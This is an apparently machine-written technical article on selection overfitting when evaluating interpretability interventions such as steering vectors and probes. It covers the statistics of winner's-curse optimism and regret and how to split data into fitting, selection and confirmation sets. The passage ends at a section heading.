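# Selection overfitting in interpretability-based interventions, and how to evaluate them on held-out data

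## Interventions drawn from a model's internals, and the choices behind a reported gain

Selection overfitting is the error of trying many versions of a method, keeping the one that scores highest on some data, and reporting that score as its performance. The score is too high because the winning version was partly lucky on those particular items. Statisticians have long known about this problem, but it has become pressing in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers now change a model's behaviour by editing its internal states, and every such edit has settings that nobody knows how to choose in advance. People increasingly propose interpretability techniques for safety auditing and regulatory compliance, where, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), unstable estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in a model.

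### What researchers read and what they change

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical mid-sized open model. For each token the model carries along a vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

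Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms the information at each position separately. Attention consists of parallel units called heads. Each head weights the earlier tokens, gathers information from their positions and writes the result into the stream. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that because each part adds its output to the stream, researchers can break the computation into contributions from separate parts. They can then alter one part and run the rest of the model. The intermediate vectors are called activations.

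A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. To train one for truthfulness, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred labeled statements, records the activation $h$ for each at one layer and one token position, and fits weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is as close as possible to the labels. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, so researchers then intervene to find out.

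The commonest intervention adds a steering vector, a direction in activation space that shifts behaviour. Its raw material is usually a set of $N$ contrastive pairs: the same prompt $x_i$ with one continuation $y_i^+$ that shows the wanted behaviour and one, $y_i^-$, that does not. The vector is the average difference between their activations at a chosen layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_i, y_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

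While the model generates text, the researcher replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction of the shift. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding $v$ with $\alpha = 1$ minimises the mean squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner, compared with any other constant shift. But the purpose of steering is to change behaviour, which the theorem doesn't cover, so Im and Li still tried six strengths between 0.5 and 3.

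Ablation instead removes a component's contribution. To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its output with zero, its average output over many inputs, or its output on an altered prompt, and measures how far the model's score falls. The size of the drop can depend on which replacement is used.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. Its encoder turns $h$ into a long list $z$ of mostly zeros, and its decoder matrix $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$, so that $h \approx Dz$. Training minimises $\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises active entries. A feature is one entry of $z$ together with its column of $D$. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it ("mentions of music", say) and can use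 its column as a steering vector. Barez and colleagues say that the standard number of features for a model's middle layers is four to eight times the dimension of the stream. With a stream of 4,096 numbers, a single layer then offers between 16,000 and 33,000 features to choose from.

### An invented project, from prompts to a published number

Suppose a team wants a chat model with 32 layers to admit when it does not know something. The team writes 200 questions that have no knowable answer and pairs each with an admission of ignorance and with a confident fabrication. It sets aside 150 further questions of the same kind for evaluation. Without steering, the model admits ignorance on 40% of those. (The project and its figures are made up; the evidence about each choice below comes from real studies.)

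The first choice is where to read the activations: at the last token of the prompt, at the last token of the answer, or averaged over the whole answer. Teams have good reason to try several positions, because the choice can greatly affect how well steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the activations across three models while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Vectors read at the end of an instruction, just before the answer begins, steered successfully 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers.

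The best wording for contrastive prompts is less clear. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from the same samples with seven prompt formats, some of which began with an instruction or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Yet no format clearly beat the others on average. Keeping the best score from such options can mislead a team, because the options can produce different results on particular questions even if they differ little in true quality.

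The team must also choose where to steer and a recipe for computing the direction. It can steer the whole residual stream at one of 32 layers, or it can rank the 1,024 heads by probe accuracy and steer only the top few, as in inference-time intervention, which makes the number of heads another setting. The recipe can be the mean difference, the direction in which the differences vary most, or the weights of a probe. Earlier work offers limited guidance on these choices. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, crossed recipes with ways of pooling tokens on one model and three behaviours. Mean differences steered better than probe weights for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but worse for sycophancy. The best layer for steering could also be well before the best layer for detection, so probe accuracy is not enough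 to choose the layer to steer.

Researchers also have to choose the steering strength, which practitioners set by what *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls "ad hoc tuning". Steering has no effect if it is too weak and damages the text if it is too strong. The evaluation suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) shows that the wanted effect and the side effects generally grow together as strength rises, so researchers can't simply pick the setting with the strongest effect, and they usually also limit the damage. For instance, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried eleven windows of layers at three strengths, or 33 settings for each direction and sign. It kept the setting with the largest change in behaviour among those whose question-answering accuracy stayed within five points of the unsteered model's. The five-point limit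 is also a choice, and another setting might have been chosen with a limit of three or ten.

The invented team must also write the system prompt for the test questions, decide what counts as success, and choose a judge to score the answers. It might count explicit admissions of ignorance, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two kinds of answer. Bajwa and Poesio used one metric for a change in the model's perception and another for the behaviour it produces, and found that the two can give conflicting results. The judge is often another language model. Ye and colleagues found that their judge agreed with independent labels 87% of the time. When they rescored everything with a second judge, the success rates rose but the main pattern did not change. An absolute figure such as "58% of answers" therefore depends more on the judge than a ranking does.

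The last choice is when to stop searching, which rarely appears in a methods section. A team whose first sweep yields a gain of three points will probably try a finer grid of strengths or another prompt, while a team whose first sweep yields eighteen will probably stop and write the paper.

Counting options gives a sense of the scale. One full setting that the team could report is a candidate.

| Choice | Options | Candidates so far |
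|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 32 |
| Strength | 10 | 320 |
| System prompt | 5 | 1,600 |
| Token position | 2 | 3,200 |
| Vector recipe | 3 | 9,600 |

With two metrics and two judges, each candidate has four possible scores, so 38,400 numbers could end up in the abstract. Few teams run the full grid. A team in a hurry fixes a strength, sweeps the layers, keeps the best layer, sweeps the strengths there, and so on, which takes only 52 runs for the choices in the table. But the team bases every step on the same 150 questions, and a different 150 might have led it to a different layer at the first step, and so to different candidates afterwards.

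### The same items pick the winner and score it

Suppose the search ends at layer 14 with a strength of 6, where the model admits ignorance on 58% of the 150 questions, and the team reports a gain of 18 points. The data are accurate, and rerunning that setting on those questions will give 58% again. The problem is that the team used the 58% both to choose this setting and to estimate how well it works on questions they haven't seen.

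Keeping the two jobs separate requires three sets of data. Researchers compute probes or steering vectors from the fitting set, here the 200 pairs, and compare candidates on the selection set, here the 150 questions. They use the confirmation set only to score the chosen candidate; the invented team has no such set. Selection optimism is the amount by which the winner's score on the selection set exceeds its expected score on fresh data from the same source.

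Many steering experiments have only two of the three sets. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) split 100 items in half, computed a vector at layer 40 from one half, and steered the model on the other. Two halves are enough if the setting is fixed beforehand. But if researchers compare layers or strengths on the second half, it becomes a selection set, and no data is left for testing. Im and Li avoided this problem when choosing the strength of their vectors. They chose among six values on a validation set and reported scores from a separate test set.

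People can also make the selection by hand. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which studies how well models can report changes to their own activations, discloses that the fixed setting for its main analysis was chosen after looking at the full sweep. A person who looks at a plot and picks a sensible-looking layer has also selected on the data, though probably less greedily than a program that takes the maximum.

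Ordinary error bars also don't account for selection. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, gives an interval for the probe's score at each layer and cautions that these intervals ignore the choice of the best layer among many. An interval for layer 14 measures uncertainty about that particular layer's score, while the published claim is about whichever layer scored highest.

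How much these choices matter varies considerably between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed for the spelling of words, found that the average overestimate per task was at most 0.019.

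Ye and colleagues chose their steering settings on the evaluation questions, but this had only a small effect on their central comparisons. They built each vector from 16 source prompts, which they kept separate from the evaluation questions. They then swept layers and strengths on the evaluation questions and reported the best score on the grid, which they acknowledge "may overstate" what a single preselected setting would achieve. In an appendix, they repeated the central comparisons over five random splits, choosing the settings on one part of the questions and scoring them on the rest. The advantage of reading activations at the end of the instruction over averaging them across the answer fell from 0.217 to 0.198 for Llama, from 0.313 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.305 to 0.281 for Gemma. The conclusion still held, probably at least in part because both methods were tuned with the same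 search, so much of the upward bias cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other.

Selection bias does not cancel out of a comparison when only one method is tuned. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tested twenty strengths for each sparse autoencoder feature on twenty instructions, while the baseline, plain prompting, had nothing to tune. Unless the best strengths are scored again on new instructions, a comparison like this favors the features, because selecting on chance variation inflates only their score.

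### Two errors that look similar

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the data used to fit the method or train the model. If 30 of the invented team's 150 questions were also among its 200 contrastive pairs, the vector would probably do unusually well on those 30, even if the team had tried only one layer and one strength. Selection overfitting can occur without this overlap. The fitting and evaluation prompts of Ye and colleagues shared no items, but their sweep still used the evaluation questions for selection. A statement that "the test questions were not used to build the vectors" therefore rules out one form of contamination but doesn't show whether those questions were used for selection.

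Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test an intervention and the data it is applied to in use. A vector derived from exam-style questions may do little in a long conversation, even if its effect on exam-style questions was measured honestly. Steering vectors seem particularly prone to this. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists poor transfer to changed prompts among their known weaknesses. A confirmation set from the same source as the selection set cannot reveal this problem. For that reason, Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on truncated statements of fact but based their conclusions on tests in scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. However, if a team runs fifty candidates on the new scenarios and reports the best, those scenarios have become its selection set and no longer provide a held-out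 test.

The three errors can occur together, and a single disappointing replication is not enough to distinguish them. Suppose the invented team's winning setting scores 58% on the original questions, 51% on fresh questions of the same kind and 44% in real conversations. The drop from 51% to 44% suggests distribution shift. The drop from 58% to 51% could come from selection, contamination or chance, since 150 questions is a small sample. To narrow down the cause, the team can take a setting it fixed before looking at any results and compare its scores on the original and fresh questions. Overlap with the fitting data would tend to raise that setting's score on the original questions too, but selection would not, because the team didn't choose the setting based on its results.

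## Why the best of many settings scores better than it is

Suppose two steering settings are equally good, and luck independently makes each measured score 3 points too high or 3 points too low, with equal chance. Each score alone is right on average. But the higher of the two is too low only if both settings were unlucky, which happens one time in four. The other three times, it is 3 points too high. A team that always reports the higher score therefore overstates its result by 1.5 points on average. In practice, the luck comes mainly from which questions ended up in the test.

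The effect doesn't depend on having two settings or on this kind of luck. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best performer. They derive the bias from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages. If candidate $k$ has true quality $\mu_k$ and its score $\hat\mu_k$ is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat\mu_k\right] \;\geq\; \max_k \mu_k$$

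On average, the top score is at least as high as the true quality of the best candidate. If the top-scoring candidate is not the best one, the score overstates its quality by more.

Economists first met this problem in auctions. Thaler (1988) describes companies that bid for a tract of land, each relying on its own expert's estimate. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and then finds that the tract is worth less than its expert thought. This winner's curse can apply even to a company that makes a profit, if the profit is smaller than expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same disappointment occurs without rival bidders, when one decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the highest. A researcher who sweeps the layers of a model and keeps the one with the best score is making the same kind of choice.

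### Equally good candidates with independent luck

To calculate the size of the effect, assume that $K$ candidates all have the same true quality $\mu$ and that candidate $k$ scores $\mu + eZ_k$. Here $e$ is the standard error of one score, and the $Z_k$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best score then averages

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat\mu_k\right] = \mu + e\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz$$

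where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The number $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. Because every candidate is truly worth $\mu$, the whole of $e\kappa_K$ is selection optimism.

The integral has no simple general solution, so people compute it numerically; *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values up to $K = 200$. A short argument does show how slowly it grows. For any $t > 0$,

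$$\exp(t\,\kappa_K) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(t \max_k Z_k)\right] \;\leq\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(t Z_k)\right] = K\exp(t^2/2)$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\kappa_K \leq (\ln K)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$. Squaring the number of candidates, for example from 30 to 900, raises this bound by only 41%.

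The bound gives the growth rate of $\kappa_K$ but approximates its value poorly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), which studies language models that rewrite their own instructions, warns against using the bound for small searches. With four candidates, the bound is 1.67, while $\kappa_K$ is 1.03.

The last column of the table below gives the formula's results for probes that each classify 70% of statements correctly in the long run. Testing them on 200 statements gives each measured accuracy a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200}$, or 3.24 percentage points.

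| Candidates $K$ | $\kappa_K$ | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ | Optimism with 200 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 5.0 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 10.5 |

With one probe for each of 32 layers, the best layer would score about 76.7% on average, even though no layer's true accuracy is above 70%. With 2,000 statements, the standard error falls to 1.02 percentage points, and the best score exceeds the true accuracy by 2.1 points on average.

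Trying ten settings produces nearly half as much optimism as trying a thousand. So a rough count of the settings a team tried is usually enough to judge its result, and the number of test items matters more. If the team tried 1,000 settings but remembers only 100, the estimated optimism drops from 10.5 points to 8.1. Using 200 test items instead of 2,000 more than triples the optimism.

### Candidates that get the same questions right

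In most sweeps, the candidates' luck is correlated because they all answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together, which doesn't help any one candidate beat the others. Neighbouring layers are especially alike because each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives.

The simplest way to include this is to assume that the noise of any two candidates has the same correlation $\rho$. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to obtain results for this case from those for independent draws. For the average of the maximum, the derivation takes one step. Write the noise of candidate $k$ as

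$$e\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k\right)$$

where $U$ is luck common to all candidates and $Z_k$ belongs to candidate $k$ alone. The common part is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages zero. What remains is

$$\text{optimism} = e\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is 0.32. The optimism for 32 equally good layers falls from 6.7 points to 2.1 with 200 test items, and from 2.1 to 0.7 with 2,000. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the optimism by as much as a tenfold increase in test items.

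A team can estimate the correlation from its own results. If two probes have the same accuracy $p$, the share $d$ of items that exactly one of them gets right is $2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)$. At 70% accuracy, independent luck would mean that any two layers differ in this way on 42% of the items. A correlation of 0.9 means 4.2%, or about 8 items in 200. Substituting $d$ into the formula gives a version that needs no estimate of $\rho$:

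$$\text{optimism} \approx \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

with $n$ the number of items. In a real sweep, layer 14 resembles layer 15 more than it resembles layer 30, so no single $d$ is right for all pairs. Using the value for the least similar pair gives an upper limit under the normal model.

Correlations can be much lower than 0.9 when the candidates are prompts. Hu and Tang found that between 44% and 60% of the noise variance in a rewritten instruction's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. This implies a $\rho$ between 0.40 and 0.56, which lowers the optimism by only a quarter to a third. Sampling answers at random, instead of always taking the model's most likely answer, tends to lower the correlation further because it adds independent noise to each candidate's result on every question.

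The luck common to all settings does not affect the average optimism, but it still shifts any particular score. With 200 items and $\rho = 0.9$, its standard deviation is 3.1 points, which is larger than the optimism of 2.1. If the winning layer loses four points on fresh data, much of that loss may be unrelated to the search.

### When some candidates really are better

So far a search has had nothing to find. Now let the true qualities of the candidates vary with a standard deviation $s$, and let each score have independent noise $e$, with both normally distributed. The measured scores then have a spread of $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$, and the share of their variance that comes from true differences is

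$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

On average the winner measures $\sigma\kappa_K$ above the average candidate. Only the fraction $h^2$ of any measured lead is real, so its true lead averages $h^2\sigma\kappa_K$. The difference is the optimism:

$$\text{optimism} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Hu and Tang, who derive this result for rewritten instructions, note that animal breeders have long used the same relation. A breeder who selects the cows with the highest milk yield can expect their daughters to keep only part of the advantage, because some of the mothers' yield came from good conditions rather than good genes.

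If 32 candidates have true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, then $\sigma$ is 3.6 and $h^2$ is 0.31. The winner scores about 7.5 points above the average candidate, but its true lead is about 2.3 points. The improvement is real, but more than two thirds of the measured lead comes from noise.

If the candidates' noise has correlation $\rho$, the formula uses $(1-\rho)e^2$ in place of $e^2$ throughout. At $\rho = 0.9$, the winner's measured score is 4.6 points above average and its true score is 3.7 points above. Shared noise makes the differences between candidates easier to see, which improves the choice as well as the accuracy of the reported score.

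Large true differences shrink the bias, though not as quickly as one might hope. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, give the average disappointment for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Both the spacing and the disappointment are in units of the standard error:

| Spacing of true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
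|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the best option is ahead by one standard error, almost two thirds of the original disappointment remains. If the standard error is 3 points, the best setting would need to be ahead by 6 to 9 points before a team could more or less ignore the problem, even with only three settings.

These formulas assume normal distributions. Hu and Tang tested them on real candidates by scoring every rewritten instruction on 600 questions. They repeatedly split the questions into two parts, used the first to choose the best rewrite in each batch, and used the second to measure its lead over the batch. When the first part had 16 questions, the winner's lead on the second part was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the first, depending on the task and model. Across nine settings and several sample sizes, the formula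 predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the distribution of effects they had observed.

The normal version overestimated how much of the lead was real in cases where a few rewrites were disastrous. Very bad candidates increase the overall spread $s$, and with it $h^2$, but have no chance of ranking first. Steering sweeps probably have the same problem, since the strongest settings often ruin the text. Those settings should be left out when estimating $h^2$ for a sweep.

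### Keeping a change only if it measures positive

Selection can inflate a score even with a single candidate. Suppose a team edits its system prompt, measures the effect, and keeps the edit only if the score rises. Suppose also that the edit is harmful: it lowers the true score by $e$, the same size as the standard deviation of the noise. The measured effect is positive only if luck adds more than $e$, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases luck adds on average

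$$e\,\frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 1.53\,e$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, an edit that lowers the true score by 3 points will look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the apparent gain will average 1.6 points. The measurement is unbiased over all the attempts, but the team keeps only the one in which noise made the edit look like an improvement.

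For an edit with true effect $\Delta$, the average overstatement after acceptance is $e\,\varphi(\Delta/e)/\Phi(\Delta/e)$. An accepted edit with no true effect is overstated by $0.80e$ on average, while one with a true effect of $2e$ is overstated by only $0.06e$. The bias is therefore worst for the edits that a team should reject. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes the general version, in which people overvalue any uncertain prospect they choose on the basis that its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold.

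This matters for papers that report only one setting. A team may have tried a single layer at a single strength, but if it would have dropped the project after a negative result, the published gain is still too high on average. Acceptance also affects later comparisons. Once a team has kept a lucky candidate, every new one has to beat an inflated score, a problem that Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) call "champion inflation" in *VHarness-SRSI*. The team can then reject a better setting.

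### A wrong score and a wrong choice

A search can go wrong by overrating the candidate that it picks or by picking the wrong one. Selection optimism measures the overrating. Selection regret measures the cost of the wrong choice: it is the true quality of the best candidate minus the true quality of the chosen one. Berman and colleagues connect the two with an identity. If $\hat k$ is the chosen candidate and $k^*$ the best one, then

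$$\underbrace{(\hat\mu_{\hat k} - \mu_{\hat k})}_{\text{optimism, on average}} - \;(\hat\mu_{\hat k} - \mu_{k^*}) \;=\; \underbrace{\mu_{k^*} - \mu_{\hat k}}_{\text{regret}}$$

The middle term is the difference between the winning score and the true quality of the best candidate, which a team may never have identified. This difference is smaller than the optimism whenever there is regret.

Disappointment is the winning estimate minus the true value of the chosen option, which is easy to confuse with the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option. The original version of Smith and Winkler's table gave an average disappointment of 0.22 at a spacing of one standard error, but the corrected figure is 0.54. They attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation. The wrong figures are close to what one gets by subtracting the true value of the best option.

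True differences between candidates also affect optimism and regret differently. The next table shows results for different true spreads, holding the number of candidates at 32 and the independent noise at 3 points. All figures are averages in points.

| True spread $s$ | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Optimism | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
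| 4 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 19.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Optimism is highest when all candidates are equally good, but the choice then does no harm because any layer would have done as well. Regret is greatest when the true differences between candidates are slightly smaller than the noise, because they are then large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably.

A search can therefore choose a good setting even when its score is badly inflated, and this seems to be common in practice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs for ordinary machine-learning models, looking for cases where the search moved to a setting that scored better than an earlier leader on validation data but worse on test data. Among runs where tuning achieved a noticeable improvement at some point, about 60%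 showed no such loss, while about 10% ended with a setting worse than the one they started from. The paper also shows that this kind of loss requires a difference between validation and true error, but that such a difference doesn't guarantee a loss.

Regret matters to an engineer who only needs a good layer for a monitoring system, while optimism matters to anyone who wants to know how well steering works or whether the gain is worth the side effects.

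### Comparing test selection with validation selection

Papers often estimate how much selection inflates a score by choosing the layer in two ways. They first report the highest test score across layers. Then they choose a layer on a separate validation set and report its test score. The drop from the first score to the second is a natural measure of this optimism, but it doesn't always equal it.

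Let $\mu^*$ be the true quality of the best layer. The highest test score averages $\mu^*$, minus the regret from choosing on the test set, plus the optimism. The score of the layer chosen on validation data averages $\mu^*$ minus the regret from choosing there. It contains no optimism, because the test set played no part in the choice. Subtracting gives

$$\text{average gap} = \text{optimism}_{\text{test}} + \text{regret}_{\text{validation}} - \text{regret}_{\text{test}}$$

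The two regrets are equal on average if the validation and test sets come from the same source and are the same size, and the team searches the same candidates on both. The gap then measures optimism. It also measures optimism if all the candidates are equally good, because both regrets are zero.

If the validation set is smaller than the test set, the gap includes additional regret from a worse choice as well as optimism. In the earlier example, 32 candidates had a true spread of 2 points and noise of 3 points on the test set. If the validation set has a quarter as many items, its noise is 6 points, and the true score of the candidate chosen there is 1.3 points above average instead of 2.3. The gap averages 6.2 points, of which 5.2 are optimism and 1.0 is additional regret. If the validation set is larger than the test set, the gap understates the optimism.

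The average fall of 0.034 in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* is a gap of this type, so it can include some regret. The worst case of 0.191 needs more caution because it was selected as the largest of 36 gaps.

The test score of the layer chosen on validation data is useful whatever the size of the sets, because it estimates how well a team will do if it searches on that much data and uses the result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should target the performance of this whole procedure. To measure optimism alone, a team can subtract the chosen layer's test score from its validation score. Both scores are for the same layer, so the difference does not include regret.

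## Dividing the data before the search begins

The invented team could have kept selection optimism out of its published score by setting some questions aside before its first sweep. The steps go in this order, because each depends on the one before:

1. Write down the claim: what improves, compared with what, on which inputs and which models.
2. Choose the unit to hold out, such as a question, a template or a whole dataset.
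3. Assign whole units at random to the fitting, selection and confirmation sets.
4. Lock the confirmation set until the search has ended. Then score the chosen candidate and the baseline on it, once.

The team might claim that steering makes one particular chat model admit ignorance more often on unanswerable questions like the ones the team wrote. To make a claim about fabrication in general, the team would need other data, and it should know this before it writes its questions.

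The team can lock the confirmation set by moving its file to a place that the sweep script cannot read. The team should debug its scoring script on the selection set, so that a bug doesn't force a second look at the confirmation answers.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, split their steering datasets into a fitting set (40% of the items), a selection set (10%) and a confirmation set (50%). They used the selection set to sweep the layers. They then separately tested the broader claim that the vectors still work under changed system and user prompts.

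### Keeping related items on the same side

Software usually splits data by assigning individual rows at random. This is a problem when rows are related. A contrastive pair shares a prompt, five rewordings share a question, and a hundred items from one template may differ only in a name. If one row from a related group is in the fitting set, another row from that group in the confirmation set isn't really new.

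Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, describes this mistake in an earlier version of the same study. The probe predicted which of two replies a person had preferred. Kirin had turned each pair of replies into two rows, the difference between their activations and its negative, and then split the rows at random. Because the probe had no intercept, getting one row right guaranteed getting the other right. The probe scored 84.5%. It scored 61.5% after Kirin kept each pair's rows together and fixed a separate error in shortening long conversations.

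A second probe, which judged each reply alone, scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, and the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label. The first version had treated this low score as evidence about how the model stores preferences. When both replies in each pair were kept in the same split, the probe scored 54.9%.

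The same fault can distort a layer sweep. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect conflicts between a text and the model's stored knowledge. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 with a random split of the rows and 0.56 with a split that kept both versions of each example together. An error this large at one layer could change which layer is selected, so any split used during selection also has to keep families together.

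Related items in the selection and confirmation sets can inflate the confirmation score even if the team trains nothing on them. Suppose every confirmation question rewords a selection question, and a setting's luck on the two wordings has a correlation of 0.6. Under the normal model, 60% of the winner's selection optimism carries over to the confirmation set. An overstatement of 5 points falls only to 3, although the team believes it has removed the whole overstatement.

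Searching for exact duplicates misses many of these families. *KinyaMed* (2026) keeps two phrases together whenever one contains the other, because training on the longer phrase exposes the model to all of the shorter one. Duplicates can also appear in the activations. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), short or templated answers produced identical averaged activations. A control probe that should have found no signal scored almost perfectly until the study put duplicates in the same fold. For any grouping, Kirin recommends counting the groups that appear on both sides of the split and confirming that there are none. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checks this in code.

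Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared ordinary folds with folds that kept all variants of a problem together, and the AUCs of its error-detecting probes differed by no more than 0.003 on all five models. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training data, but dropping them changed the overall AUC by only 0.006. In one domain the AUC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, though only 31 test cases remained there. The probes in both studies detected strong signals, so memorising families probably could not have raised their scores much. It could have raised the score of Kirin's probe much more, because that probe's signal was weak.

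### Matching the held-out unit to the claim

Broader claims need larger held-out units:

| Claim | Unit to hold out |
|---|---|
| It works on new questions of this kind | Question, with all its rewordings |
| It works however the question is phrased | Template |
| It works on data from other sources | Dataset |
| The recipe works for other behaviours | Behaviour |
| The recipe works on other models | Model |

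In the last two rows, the team tests the procedure for finding a vector rather than one particular vector. For each held-out behaviour or model, the team computes a new vector and chooses the layer by the same rule as before.

The unit also determines how much evidence there is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are still only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Likewise, 600 questions from 30 templates count as only 30 units for a claim about new templates. Repeating a question-level split many times gives a steadier estimate, but it doesn't test whether the result holds on new templates. Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets but only two models, so their study provides far more evidence about new datasets than about new models.

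In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a probe for malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each of 17 datasets in turn. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could predict the label from the dataset's style. A gap remained among datasets that contained both kinds. The two high scores are accurate for new prompts from familiar sources, but a deployed detector will receive prompts from unfamiliar ones.

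Holding out several domains may still not be enough. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or fictional, transferred well to the other four. The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, but this left no held-out domain to test whether it would work on another kind of lie.

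The selection set also has to match the claim. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning that they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. Layer 4 and a much better layer can therefore look equally good in a sweep on plain statements, and the selection set has to include negations to reveal the difference.

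Probes can still work after some changes of wording. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical answers mostly kept working when the register changed, but negation and a change of corpus caused failures.

### How many confirmation items a gain needs

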